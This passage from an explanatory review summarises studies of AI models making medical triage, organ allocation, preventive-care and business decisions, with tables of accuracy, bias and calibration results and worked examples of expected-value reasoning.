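| GPT-4.1-mini | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The instructions asked for a doctor's answers, so the overall agreement is weak evidence of what the models would recommend on their own. But imitating doctors doesn't explain why the models chose lifestyle services less often than the doctors did. Avnat and colleagues suspect a bias in the clinical text used for training but did not test this explanation.

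### An average that favours short lists

Avnat and colleagues scored each list by the average life-years gained per service chosen. In each of the short visits, four of the seven models beat the doctors. GPT-4.1-mini did best, by about 0.3 years per service for the woman and 0.9 for the man, although it almost never chose diet or exercise. GPT-5-mini chose diet or exercise more often than any other model and scored no better than the doctors.

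This score favours short lists. For the man, a list with only smoking on it would score about 5. Adding weight loss would lower the score to about 3.75, even though the total gain would rise from 5 years to 7.5 if the two gains can be added together. The score also ignores how long each discussion takes, so it can't be used to tell who made the best use of the five minutes. The researchers partly corrected for length by comparing each list with the best possible list of the same length. Neither the doctors nor any model reached that standard for either patient, in either the long or the short visit.

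The models' ratings varied much less than the doctors'. For the woman's short visit, the typical standard deviation on the five-point scale was 0.55 for the models and 1.39 for the doctors. The comparison is between one model playing 137 doctors and 137 real doctors, who may disagree for good reasons, so the doctors' wider spread doesn't show that any one of them is inconsistent. Both groups' ratings varied more when time was short.

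In a second experiment, the models received the doctors' average ratings and revised them for the patient's benefit. Only 11% of the combinations of model, prompt and visit produced a significant improvement, mostly in the long visits. In the short visits, the revised lists typically scored no better than the doctors'. But the models had been told to balance a high average gain with a high total gain, and the score measured only the average, so some low-scoring revisions may have been reasonable attempts to raise the total.

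### One kidney and two patients

In these visits, all the benefit goes to one patient. When two patients need the same treatment, someone must also decide who benefits. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave this decision to 12 models and ran seven of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

Two patients need the only available kidney, and whoever doesn't get it will probably die within a year. They are identical except that patient B smoked, drank heavily or used drugs, which can damage the kidneys. Patient B has since stopped, is unlikely to start again and has the same life expectancy as patient A. The model could choose A, choose B or decide at random.

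In an earlier study with the same scenarios, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to A and 3.2% gave it to B. The models decided at random in 82.6% of trials. Yet in a separate set of scenarios, in which A had already received the kidney, the models rated patient B's responsibility much as people did (first three rows of the table).

| Average rating | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| B is responsible for the behaviour (1–5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
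| B is responsible for the organ failure (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| B is responsible for not getting the kidney (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Deciding by B's behaviour would be unfair (1–7) | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| It is B's own fault if A gets the kidney (1–7) | 4.84 | 2.90 |

The gap in the title is between judging a patient responsible and letting that judgement affect who gets treated. Most people in the earlier study let it affect their choices, but most of the models did not. Reasoning tended to widen the gap. It raised most models' ratings of responsibility, while the share of random choices rose from 81.5% to 88%.

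The models and people agreed less about responsibility in the scenarios where the models had to allocate the kidney. The models rated B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 3.9 out of 7, while people rated it at 5.2. Most of the difference came from cases where B could not easily have known the risk. The models' rating fell from 5.1 when B knew to 2.1 when B had no easy way to find out, while people's ratings hardly changed. The models also excused patients who had received false reassurance, whether it came from a person or an AI agent.

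Hosseini and colleagues examined the written reasoning of five of the models to see whether they had overlooked B's responsibility. In 279 trials, a model rated B highly responsible and still decided at random. In 97% of these, the text acknowledged B's responsibility but gave fairness as the reason to set it aside. The researchers sorted the texts mainly by keyword, and a model's stated reasons may not have determined its choice.

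In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested older models on choices between patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. The models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, and they rarely chose to flip a coin when given that option. Their answers were also more uniform than people's. About 17% of human answers went against the majority choice, while only 0.2–6% of each model's answers went against its own usual choice.

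Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the patients differed. Age and general health are common grounds for choosing between patients, whereas the patients in their scenarios differed only in past behaviour that did not affect their prospects. The results for drinking fit this explanation. A model in the earlier study may have preferred the lighter drinker because it predicted a better transplant result, and the later study ruled that reason out. But the two studies used different models, so newer training could also explain the change.

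### Waste or a different value

An allocation is inefficient if the same resources could have achieved more of the same goal. If the doctor with ten minutes wants to gain as many life-years as possible, we can show by arithmetic that spending all ten on diet is a mistake. But an allocation that gains fewer life-years may serve a different goal. A benchmark marks both kinds of allocation as wrong, so the score alone can't distinguish them.

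Efficiency doesn't favour any choice in the kidney task, because the kidney adds the same number of years whoever gets it. Suppose instead that it would give patient A ten more years and patient B eight. Tossing a coin to give them an equal chance would yield 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9 years on average, one fewer than choosing A. The coin toss is an error if the hospital has told the model to maximise life-years, but it is the right choice if the hospital wants equal chances. Models face the same trade-off between efficiency and equality in some business tasks.

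The models' random choices are arguably errors. The public donates the organs, and if most people think past behaviour should count, a model that advises a hospital should not apply another principle without disclosing it. Hosseini and colleagues add that agreement on the first step, whether a patient is responsible, could mislead a doctor. She expects the model's recommendation to follow from that judgement and may not notice that it doesn't.

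However, a survey shows what people think, not whether they are right. People were also far from unanimous. Nearly a third did not choose patient A, and the average answer on whether deciding by behaviour would be unfair was almost exactly neutral. One can believe that a smoker helped cause his own illness and still think that death is too harsh a consequence. Hosseini and colleagues link the human majority's choice to the idea of desert, meaning that people should bear the consequences of what they did, and the models' answers to theories of equal treatment such as the philosopher John Rawls's. They do not claim that either is correct, and they note that the human participants were mainly Western and educated.

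The second reading fits the evidence better, because the models rated it unfair to decide by behaviour and then mostly declined to do so. Some results are hard to defend on either view, though. When the researchers asked about the allocation with no other questions or scenarios in the conversation, random choices fell from 83% to 64%, although the patients were the same. GPT-5.4-mini gave the kidney to patient B in about a fifth of trials, which neither desert nor equal treatment justifies.

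The preventive-care results look more like inefficiency, but that judgment also depends on the goal. The doctors in Zhang and colleagues' survey considered quality of life as important as its length, and 61% said the patient's interest mattered. A patient who came in with a cough may not want to discuss her weight, and the survey allowed for later visits. A model that never mentions diet in a five-minute slot could be following a sensible rule about advice that patients seldom take, or it could be neglecting a service worth two years of life.

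To find out which, a tester would have to state the goal, the minutes each service takes and the chance that the patient follows the advice. If the model still chose a list that was worse for that goal, the choice would be an error whatever one's values. A tester could run a similar test for kidneys by giving the model a hospital's rule, such as equal chances or longest expected survival, and checking that its choices changed when the rule did.

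## Chatbots telling patients how urgently to seek care

Many people now ask a chatbot whether they need to see a doctor, and how soon. Sorting patients by urgency is called triage. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, which can be fatal. Over-triage means advising more urgent care than the patient needs, which usually wastes time and money.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health service, starting two days after its launch in January. The service ran on a version of GPT-5-mini at the time.

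### Sixty cases, sixteen versions of each

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios and turned each into two written patient cases (vignettes). One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as lab results and vital signs. They then wrote 16 versions of every vignette by varying four details: the patient's race (black or white), the patient's sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made care hard to get. This produced 60 × 16 = 960 prompts, each sent in a new conversation.

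The prompt told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message and to reply with a short explanation, a confidence percentage and one of four letters. A meant staying at home, B seeing a doctor within weeks, C seeing one within 24–48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. The model had to choose a letter even when it would normally have asked a question.

Three doctors independently used clinical guidelines to set the correct level for each vignette, and they agreed closely. They accepted only one level for half the vignettes and two neighbouring levels for the other half. The table shows the results for the vignettes with a single correct level.

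| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health over-triaged non-urgent patients in 83 of 128 responses, or 65%, mostly by recommending a routine appointment. It sent none of them to the emergency department. The 35% in the paper's abstract is the share of correct answers for these cases, not the over-triage rate. Over-triage fell from 95% when the prompt gave only symptoms to 34% when it included test results.

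### Naming the danger and advising a wait

One of the emergencies was diabetic ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal condition in which a shortage of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. Guidelines treat it as an emergency even when it looks mild. The patient was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who was thirsty and slightly sick but could sip water. When the prompt included lab results, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in 5 of 16 responses.

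The study's supplement includes some of the explanations. One described the results as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" and noted that the patient was alert and keeping fluids down. Another called the potassium and creatinine levels reassuring, then added that ketoacidosis can progress. The lab results that confirmed the disease also included normal values, which the explanations cited as reasons to wait. When the prompt left out the lab results, all 16 responses recommended the emergency department.

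The other emergency was an asthma attack in a 36-year-old who had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health under-triaged it in 28 of 32 responses. One response described the raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but still advised waiting. Several responses mentioned that the patient could speak in full sentences.

In these responses the model had the relevant facts and still made the wrong choice by the doctors' standard. A stable patient may get worse by tomorrow, and the treatment threshold for such a dangerous condition is low, so even a modest chance of getting worse justifies seeking care now.

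The 52% figure covers only these two diagnoses, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. During peer review, the researchers added cases for four textbook emergencies, which were stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the main artery. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses to these cases right. Across all six emergencies, it under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Both percentages depend on which diseases the researchers included, so neither estimates how often it would miss a real emergency.

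A reviewer in the study's peer review file also objected that the model mostly gave the same answer to all 16 versions of each case, so it "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". The 64 emergency responses are closer to four cases repeated 16 times than to 64 separate emergencies.

### A friend's opinion, race and sex

Some prompts included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", while others reported a false alarm. In the vignettes with two acceptable levels of urgency, the advice shifted in 8 of 240 responses without a remark and in 32 of 240 with one, so the raw odds rose about 4.5 times. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases.

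The effect on safety was smaller than the odds ratio suggests. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 40, 32 followed a remark, and 30 of those stayed within the range the doctors accepted. In the clear urgent and emergency cases, the under-triage rate was 13.4% with a remark and 17.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance. A friend's opinion can change the advice when two answers are reasonable, but the test doesn't show that it makes the model miss a clear emergency.

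Race and sex had no statistically significant effect. In the clear urgent and emergency cases, under-triage was 17.0% for black patients and 14.3% for white patients, and the figures for women and men were the same. The data are compatible with a range from 8 percentage points less under-triage for black patients to 14 points more. For ketoacidosis with lab results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 4 of 8 responses for black patients and 1 of 8 for white patients. If race made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 28% of the time, so the test neither establishes nor rules out racial bias.

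Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts to see when ChatGPT displayed its banner linking to a crisis line. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. For one patient who had thought of a specific method, it appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only symptoms but in none of the 16 when the prompt added normal blood tests, although the danger was the same. The researchers consider this possibly the most serious failure they found, because users can't learn when to rely on a safeguard that appears unpredictably.

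### Whether the failure survives a change of format

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that it was still improving the model before a wider release.

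Ramaswamy and colleagues expected this objection and argue that their test was, if anything, too easy, because real patients leave out symptoms and misapply good advice, while the vignettes were complete and well organised.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. They gave the 60 original vignettes, without the variations in race, sex and other details, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used the original prompt and three alternatives. One kept the original wording but let the model answer freely. The other two presented the same facts as a patient might describe them, with one asking for a free answer and the other for a single letter. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also converted all the free answers into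 letters.

The table shows how often, in per cent, the six models sent the patient to the emergency department in the four emergency vignettes. For free answers, the figures are averages of the results from the two judging models.

| | Original prompt | Original wording, free answer | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
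| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 100 | 50 | 38 | 100 |
| Asthma, with test results | 100 | 92 | 63 | 100 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 33 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| All four | 83 | 65 | 50 | 79 |

Under-triage was 17% with the original prompt and 50% when the models answered a patient's message in their own words. OpenAI's reply would suggest the opposite. The researchers now withdraw the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that natural conversation fixed the models' triage.

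But the free answers were better than their scores suggest. Every one that counted as under-triage received a C (care within 24–48 hours), although the advice was typically to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without lab results, the advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The four-letter scale has no level for same-day care and no way to record conditional advice. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free answers made going to hospital depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

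Answers to the symptom-only asthma case scored badly in every format. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the patient had to go to the emergency department immediately, while three doctors who followed published guidelines thought the patient did. Some of the remaining error may therefore reflect disagreement among doctors, and some may reflect the chatbots' weakness at assessing patients who look stable while getting worse.

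The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in their region. In the original data, it made one error on the four emergency vignettes in their basic form. That 25% error rate is a fairer comparison with the 17% than the headline 52% is. Over all 60 basic vignettes with the original prompt, ChatGPT Health gave acceptable advice 80.0% of the time and the six newer models 81.8%.

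Two other studies tested newer models on different cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged high-risk cases in 4 of 50 responses (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 in 11 (22%). *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 under-triaged emergencies. The chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 of those answers and in 96% of their answers overall, so users could not have spotted the errors from the confidence ratings.

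The failure therefore persists, but its size depends heavily on the cases and the scoring. None of this evidence covers what OpenAI considers normal use, a conversation in which the model asks questions and the patient answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important missing experiment is a test with scripted replies to the model's questions.

### Real people in conversation

A trial at Oxford did let people talk with chatbots, though with older models. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Each participant read one or two of ten invented scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

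The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+, made by Cohere, searches the internet before answering. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers.

Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no person involved.

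| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation: mentions a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone: picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did as well on the level of care but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. For example, if a third of the chatbot users had named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

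The table shows that accuracy fell at two points. The models almost always named a relevant condition when given the full scenario, but they did so in only about two-thirds of conversations with users, because people often left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. Even when a model named a relevant condition, many people didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

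Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people sent the model very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

Letting the model ask for missing facts isn't enough to fix triage, because it has to ask the right questions and the patient has to recognise the important part of the reply. Bean and colleagues also had a model play the patient, which is cheaper than testing a chatbot with real people. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time, much more often than real people did, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

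The three models are now far out of date, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but they doubt the gain would automatically reach users, since the three tested could already produce most of the answers. The participants were also not ill. Someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully, or panic and leave more out.

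### What another question is worth

A model may miss a fact that would change its advice if it asks no questions, but asking about everything takes time that an emergency patient may not have. Decision theorists compare these approaches using the value of information, which is how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before choosing. A fact that could not change the choice has no value for that choice, even if it seems relevant.

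Suppose a woman with diabetes feels sick and has a 30% chance of ketoacidosis. With the losses from the earlier example of flagging patients (20 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm), going to hospital has an expected loss of 0.7, and she should go if she must decide now.

Now suppose a home test could settle the question in an hour, and that an hour's delay adds a loss of 1 if she is ill. Testing first has an expected loss of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, because she goes to hospital only if she needs to. Going at once has an expected loss of 0.7, so the test is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the chatbot should tell her to take it. If the delay added a loss of 3, testing first would have an expected loss of 0.9, and she should go to hospital at once.

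A weaker test might lower the probability only to 10% when the result is good. With a threshold of about 5%, she should go whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing even if it is free. Similarly, the normal potassium level in the ketoacidosis vignette should not change the decision, because under the guidelines a patient with ketoacidosis needs emergency care whether or not her potassium is normal.

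*When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models can tell when they have enough information. It used 15 medical scoring systems, which add up points for a patient's risk factors. One, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

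The number of known facts is a poor guide to whether a doctor can decide. Two facts are enough for an 80-year-old with heart failure, because the score is already 2 and no other answer can lower it. But if a doctor knows only that a patient has high blood pressure and does not have heart failure or diabetes, the score could still be anything from 1 to 4, depending on the patient's age and stroke history.

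The models saw one case of each kind and had to say which could be decided. The researchers then added a relevant fact to one of the cases that didn't change the correct answer. There were nine versions of each of the 120 basic pairs, or 1,080 pairs in total. The table gives error rates, and guessing would produce 50%.

| | No fact added | Added to the decidable case | Added to the undecidable case |
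|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 34.2% | 23.3% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5, maximum reasoning | 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no reasoning | 42.5% | 35.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high reasoning | 12.5% | 4.2% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 10.0% | 5.0% | 24.2% |

An extra relevant fact made the models more likely to call a case decidable, even when it wasn't. Watanabe and colleagues call this "factor coverage bias", the tendency to treat the amount of relevant information as a sign that a decision is possible. Longer text does not explain the bias, because irrelevant sentences of the same length made models that answered without reasoning less likely to call a case decidable. Reasoning largely removed the effect of the irrelevant sentences. It also reduced errors of every kind, but an extra relevant fact still misled most of the models.

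For GPT-5.5 at maximum reasoning, errors rose from 2 to 6 in 120 pairs, which could be chance. The cases were also very short, and the models had to choose between two of them rather than decide whether to question a patient. If the bias carries over to conversations, a model might give a confident answer too early when a patient describes ten symptoms but omits the decisive one, and ask more questions when a patient's first two sentences already justify an ambulance.

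### Whether a doctor would catch the error

Many plans for medical AI rely on a doctor to review the model's output. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested this safeguard with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

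Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

These averages include the three cases without errors. If the second group did as well as the first on those, it scored about 62% on the other three. Consulting the model was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors did. The effect on a doctor who read a wrong recommendation was therefore probably larger than 14 points.

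Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the system and made its first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so the figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product misleads them.

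Liu and colleagues cite Qazi's trial and the ChatGPT Health test to question whether a doctor's oversight can make up for a model's errors. Qazi's trial gives good reason for that doubt, but it had no group of doctors working without the model. It shows that bad recommendations are worse than good ones, but not whether a model that is sometimes wrong is worse than no model. On that question, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes one earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, and another in which the improvement was modest.

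A person using ChatGPT at home has no doctor to review the answer. She must catch any errors herself, with far less training than the doctors who missed the planted ones.

### Compared with having no advice

As with financial advice, a flawed chatbot may be better than nothing for people who can't reach or afford a professional. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* criticises ChatGPT Health's triage but accepts that chatbots can help with low-stakes tasks such as explaining medical terms, summarising test results and preparing questions for an appointment.

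For urgent decisions, the benefit of a chatbot's advice depends on what people would have done without it. Suppose 100 people have emergencies like the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, and 40 of them would go to hospital on their own. Instead, all 100 ask a chatbot that sends 48% of them to hospital, whatever they had planned, and all follow its advice. Eight more people go to hospital than would have gone without the chatbot. About 29 of the 48 who go would have stayed at home, while about 21 people who would have gone now wait. If 60 of the 100 would have gone on their own, the same chatbot would reduce the number who go by 12.

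ChatGPT Health told every patient with a stroke or another textbook emergency to go to hospital, so following its advice could only increase the number who went. These are also the emergencies people are most likely to recognise without help.

The Oxford trial is the best available comparison with what people do now, and it found no improvement in the level of care chosen by people who used a chatbot. Most of the control group used the internet, so the result applies to someone choosing between a chatbot and a search engine. It doesn't show whether a chatbot would help someone who would otherwise have to guess.

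The case for using a chatbot is strongest when a patient plans to stay at home. Advice to go to hospital may save her life, and advice to wait leaves her no worse off unless it also stops her from reconsidering when she gets worse. If she already plans to go to hospital, only advice to wait could change her decision, and in an emergency that advice is wrong.

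## Models that buy, price and manage money themselves

A patient or saver can ignore a chatbot's advice, but when a company lets an agent place its orders or set its prices, the agent's choices take effect directly. The agent often has to learn how its market works by acting in it. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025 on three business tasks of this kind.

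### Learning a business by trial

In each task the agent acts up to 100 times, sees the result of each action and can keep notes for later.

- In procurement, it buys equipment within a budget. It sees the prices but not how useful each product is, and after each order it learns only how many workers the whole order would support.
- In scheduling, it matches workers to tasks without knowing their preferences. A match has a problem if a worker and a task would both be better off with each other than with their current partners. After each attempt, the agent learns about a few of these problems.
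- In pricing, it sets prices while demand drifts steadily or moves in a cycle.

The hardest versions have 100 products to buy, 50 workers to match or ten products to price.

Procurement is difficult partly because products in one category can replace each other, while different categories are needed together. If S₁ to Sₖ are the total usefulness of the purchases in each of k categories, then

workers supported = (S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₖ)^(1/k)

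With two categories, totals of 9 and 9 support nine workers, while totals of 17 and 1 support only about four. An agent that finds a bargain on desks and spends most of its budget on them will therefore do badly.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 99.6 out of 100 on the hardest procurement tasks and found the best possible order in 8 of 12. Models that reason before answering stayed within the budget more often than the others, and they used more of it.

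The models differed more clearly on scheduling. A score of 100 means the final assignment had no problems, and 0 means it had as many as a random assignment. The last column shows how many items the models ranked in notes that discussed preferences. For example, a note that worker 1 prefers task 10 to task 4 to task 1 counts as three items.

| | Score, hardest level | Average longest ranking in notes |
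|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.5 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.3 | 2.2 |
| o4-mini | 19.8 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.7 |

GPT-4.1 wrote about preferences as often as GPT-5 did, but it rarely combined more than two at a time. The weaker models also tended to propose assignments with a problem they had already been told about.

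The models' main difficulty in pricing was noticing that the market was changing. With a single product, Gemini 3 Pro Preview closely anticipated the changes in 10 of 12 cases, while GPT-5 adapted much less well. Scores on the hardest pricing tasks rose about 18 points a year across the models' release dates, compared with 41 for procurement and 50 for scheduling.

An agent that scores 90 out of 100 can still lose a business money. A shop that spends £95 on stock and sells it for £100 makes £5. If its agent's purchases are worth 10% less to customers, the shop takes in £90 and loses £5. Fish and colleagues likewise say that in industries with thin margins, an agent might be worth using only if it consistently scored above 90 or 95.

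### Revenue against equal pay

For business decisions with no single right answer, the researchers designed "litmus tests" that measure a model's tendencies. In one, the agent assigns tasks to four workers over 30 rounds. Larger tasks pay more, and some workers bring in much more revenue per unit of work than others. The agent has two conflicting goals, to maximise the company's revenue and to minimise differences in pay, and the instructions don't specify how much each matters.

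A smaller version shows the conflict with two tasks per round, one of 50 units and one of 10. Workers earn £1 per unit. One worker brings in £19 of revenue per unit, and the other brings in £1.

| Over two rounds | Revenue | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| The productive worker always gets the large task | £1,920 | £100 and £20 |
| The workers take turns | £1,200 | £60 each |

In the real test, equal pay cost about 30% of the highest possible revenue. Scores ranged from 0, if the agent chose equality, to 1, if it chose revenue. Fifteen of the 16 models scored below 0.35, including GPT-4.1 at 0.00, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.69. A company that switched to Gemini 3 Pro Preview from another model could therefore change how it pays its staff without anyone deciding to.

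The average can also mislead. Each run of Claude 4.1 Opus scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, but its average of 0.19 looks like a mild preference for equality. Two branches of the same company could get opposite policies from it. Claude 4.5 Opus was much more consistent, and almost all its runs were close to full equality.

To check that a model's score reflected a choice rather than a lack of skill, the researchers also gave each model one goal at a time. All but Gemini 1.5 Pro did well at both, so most could have produced either result if asked.

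A second litmus test asked models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. The choices implied annual interest rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those rates, GPT-5 mini would wait a year for $108, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet would take the $100 now. Neither rate suits every user. For example, someone paying 20% interest on a credit card should take $100 now over $115 in a year, but all 16 models would wait at their average rates. When the prompt stated the interest rate to use, the models chose correctly at least 94% of the time, so the remedy is to find out the user's rate and include it in the prompt.

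### Which jobs to accept

An agent that takes on paid work must judge whether it can do the job. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of contracts to write short computer programs. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it failed, while a model that declined neither gained nor lost money.

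Each of the 512 trials had nine contracts. Before each decision, the model stated its chance of success, and it could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, as would declining them all. A model that knew exactly which jobs it could do would earn $4.50 per trial.

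All the models were overconfident. On average they expected to succeed more than half the time, even after eight contracts' worth of experience. Most could still tell easier jobs from harder ones better than chance. If their estimates are taken as true, their decisions were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility.

Consistency did not protect them. If p is the chance of success, the expected profit from accepting is

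p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

so a risk-neutral model should accept whenever p is above 50%. Take a job that the model has a 40% chance of completing. If it knew this, it would expect to lose 20 cents and would decline. If it believes the chance is 60%, it expects to gain 20 cents and accepts. Over 100 such jobs it expects to make $20 and instead loses $20, although it has applied the right rule every time.

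The same error does no harm on other jobs. A model that adds 20 points to every estimate still correctly accepts a job with a 70% chance of success and declines one with a 20% chance. The error changes its decision, and loses money on average, only when the true chance is between 30% and 50%. Larger penalties make these mistakes more expensive. If failure cost $4, a model should accept only jobs with a chance of success above 80%. If it estimated 85% when the true chance was 65%, it would expect to gain 25 cents but would lose 75 cents on average.

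Experience helped some models. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Its gains on good jobs offset its losses on bad ones only because the researchers had set the success rate at one half. On a harder set of jobs, the same behaviour would lose money.

Claude improved mostly by becoming more cautious. Its stated confidence fell only slightly, and it barely got better at predicting which jobs it could do. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, which happened to offset its overconfidence. The two errors might not cancel out if the stakes changed.

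Wang and colleagues' exam experiment was less reassuring, because models kept answering questions they should have skipped given their own stated confidence. One difference is that models in the contract experiment had step-by-step reasoning switched off, since otherwise they could have solved the problem before giving an estimate.

In a related test on longer programming tasks, models could use tools up to 70 times and estimated their chance of success again after each use. Reasoning did not fix overconfidence, as the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted their success no better than the others. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. An agent that grows more confident while failing at a delegated job has less reason to stop and tell its client.

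### Shopping for someone else

A shopping agent chooses between products that differ in several ways, and the shop decides how to arrange them. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to measure what affects the agent's choice. Each page showed eight products of one type, such as office lamps or toothpaste, in two rows of four. The researchers shuffled the positions, changed the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick" at random. They generated 500 pages for each of eight product types and tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

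All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column while Gemini leaned towards the right. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised Claude's chance of selecting it about fivefold, from 4.5%.

To compare these effects, the researchers gave each product a score U and estimated how each feature changed it. The chance that an agent picks product j is

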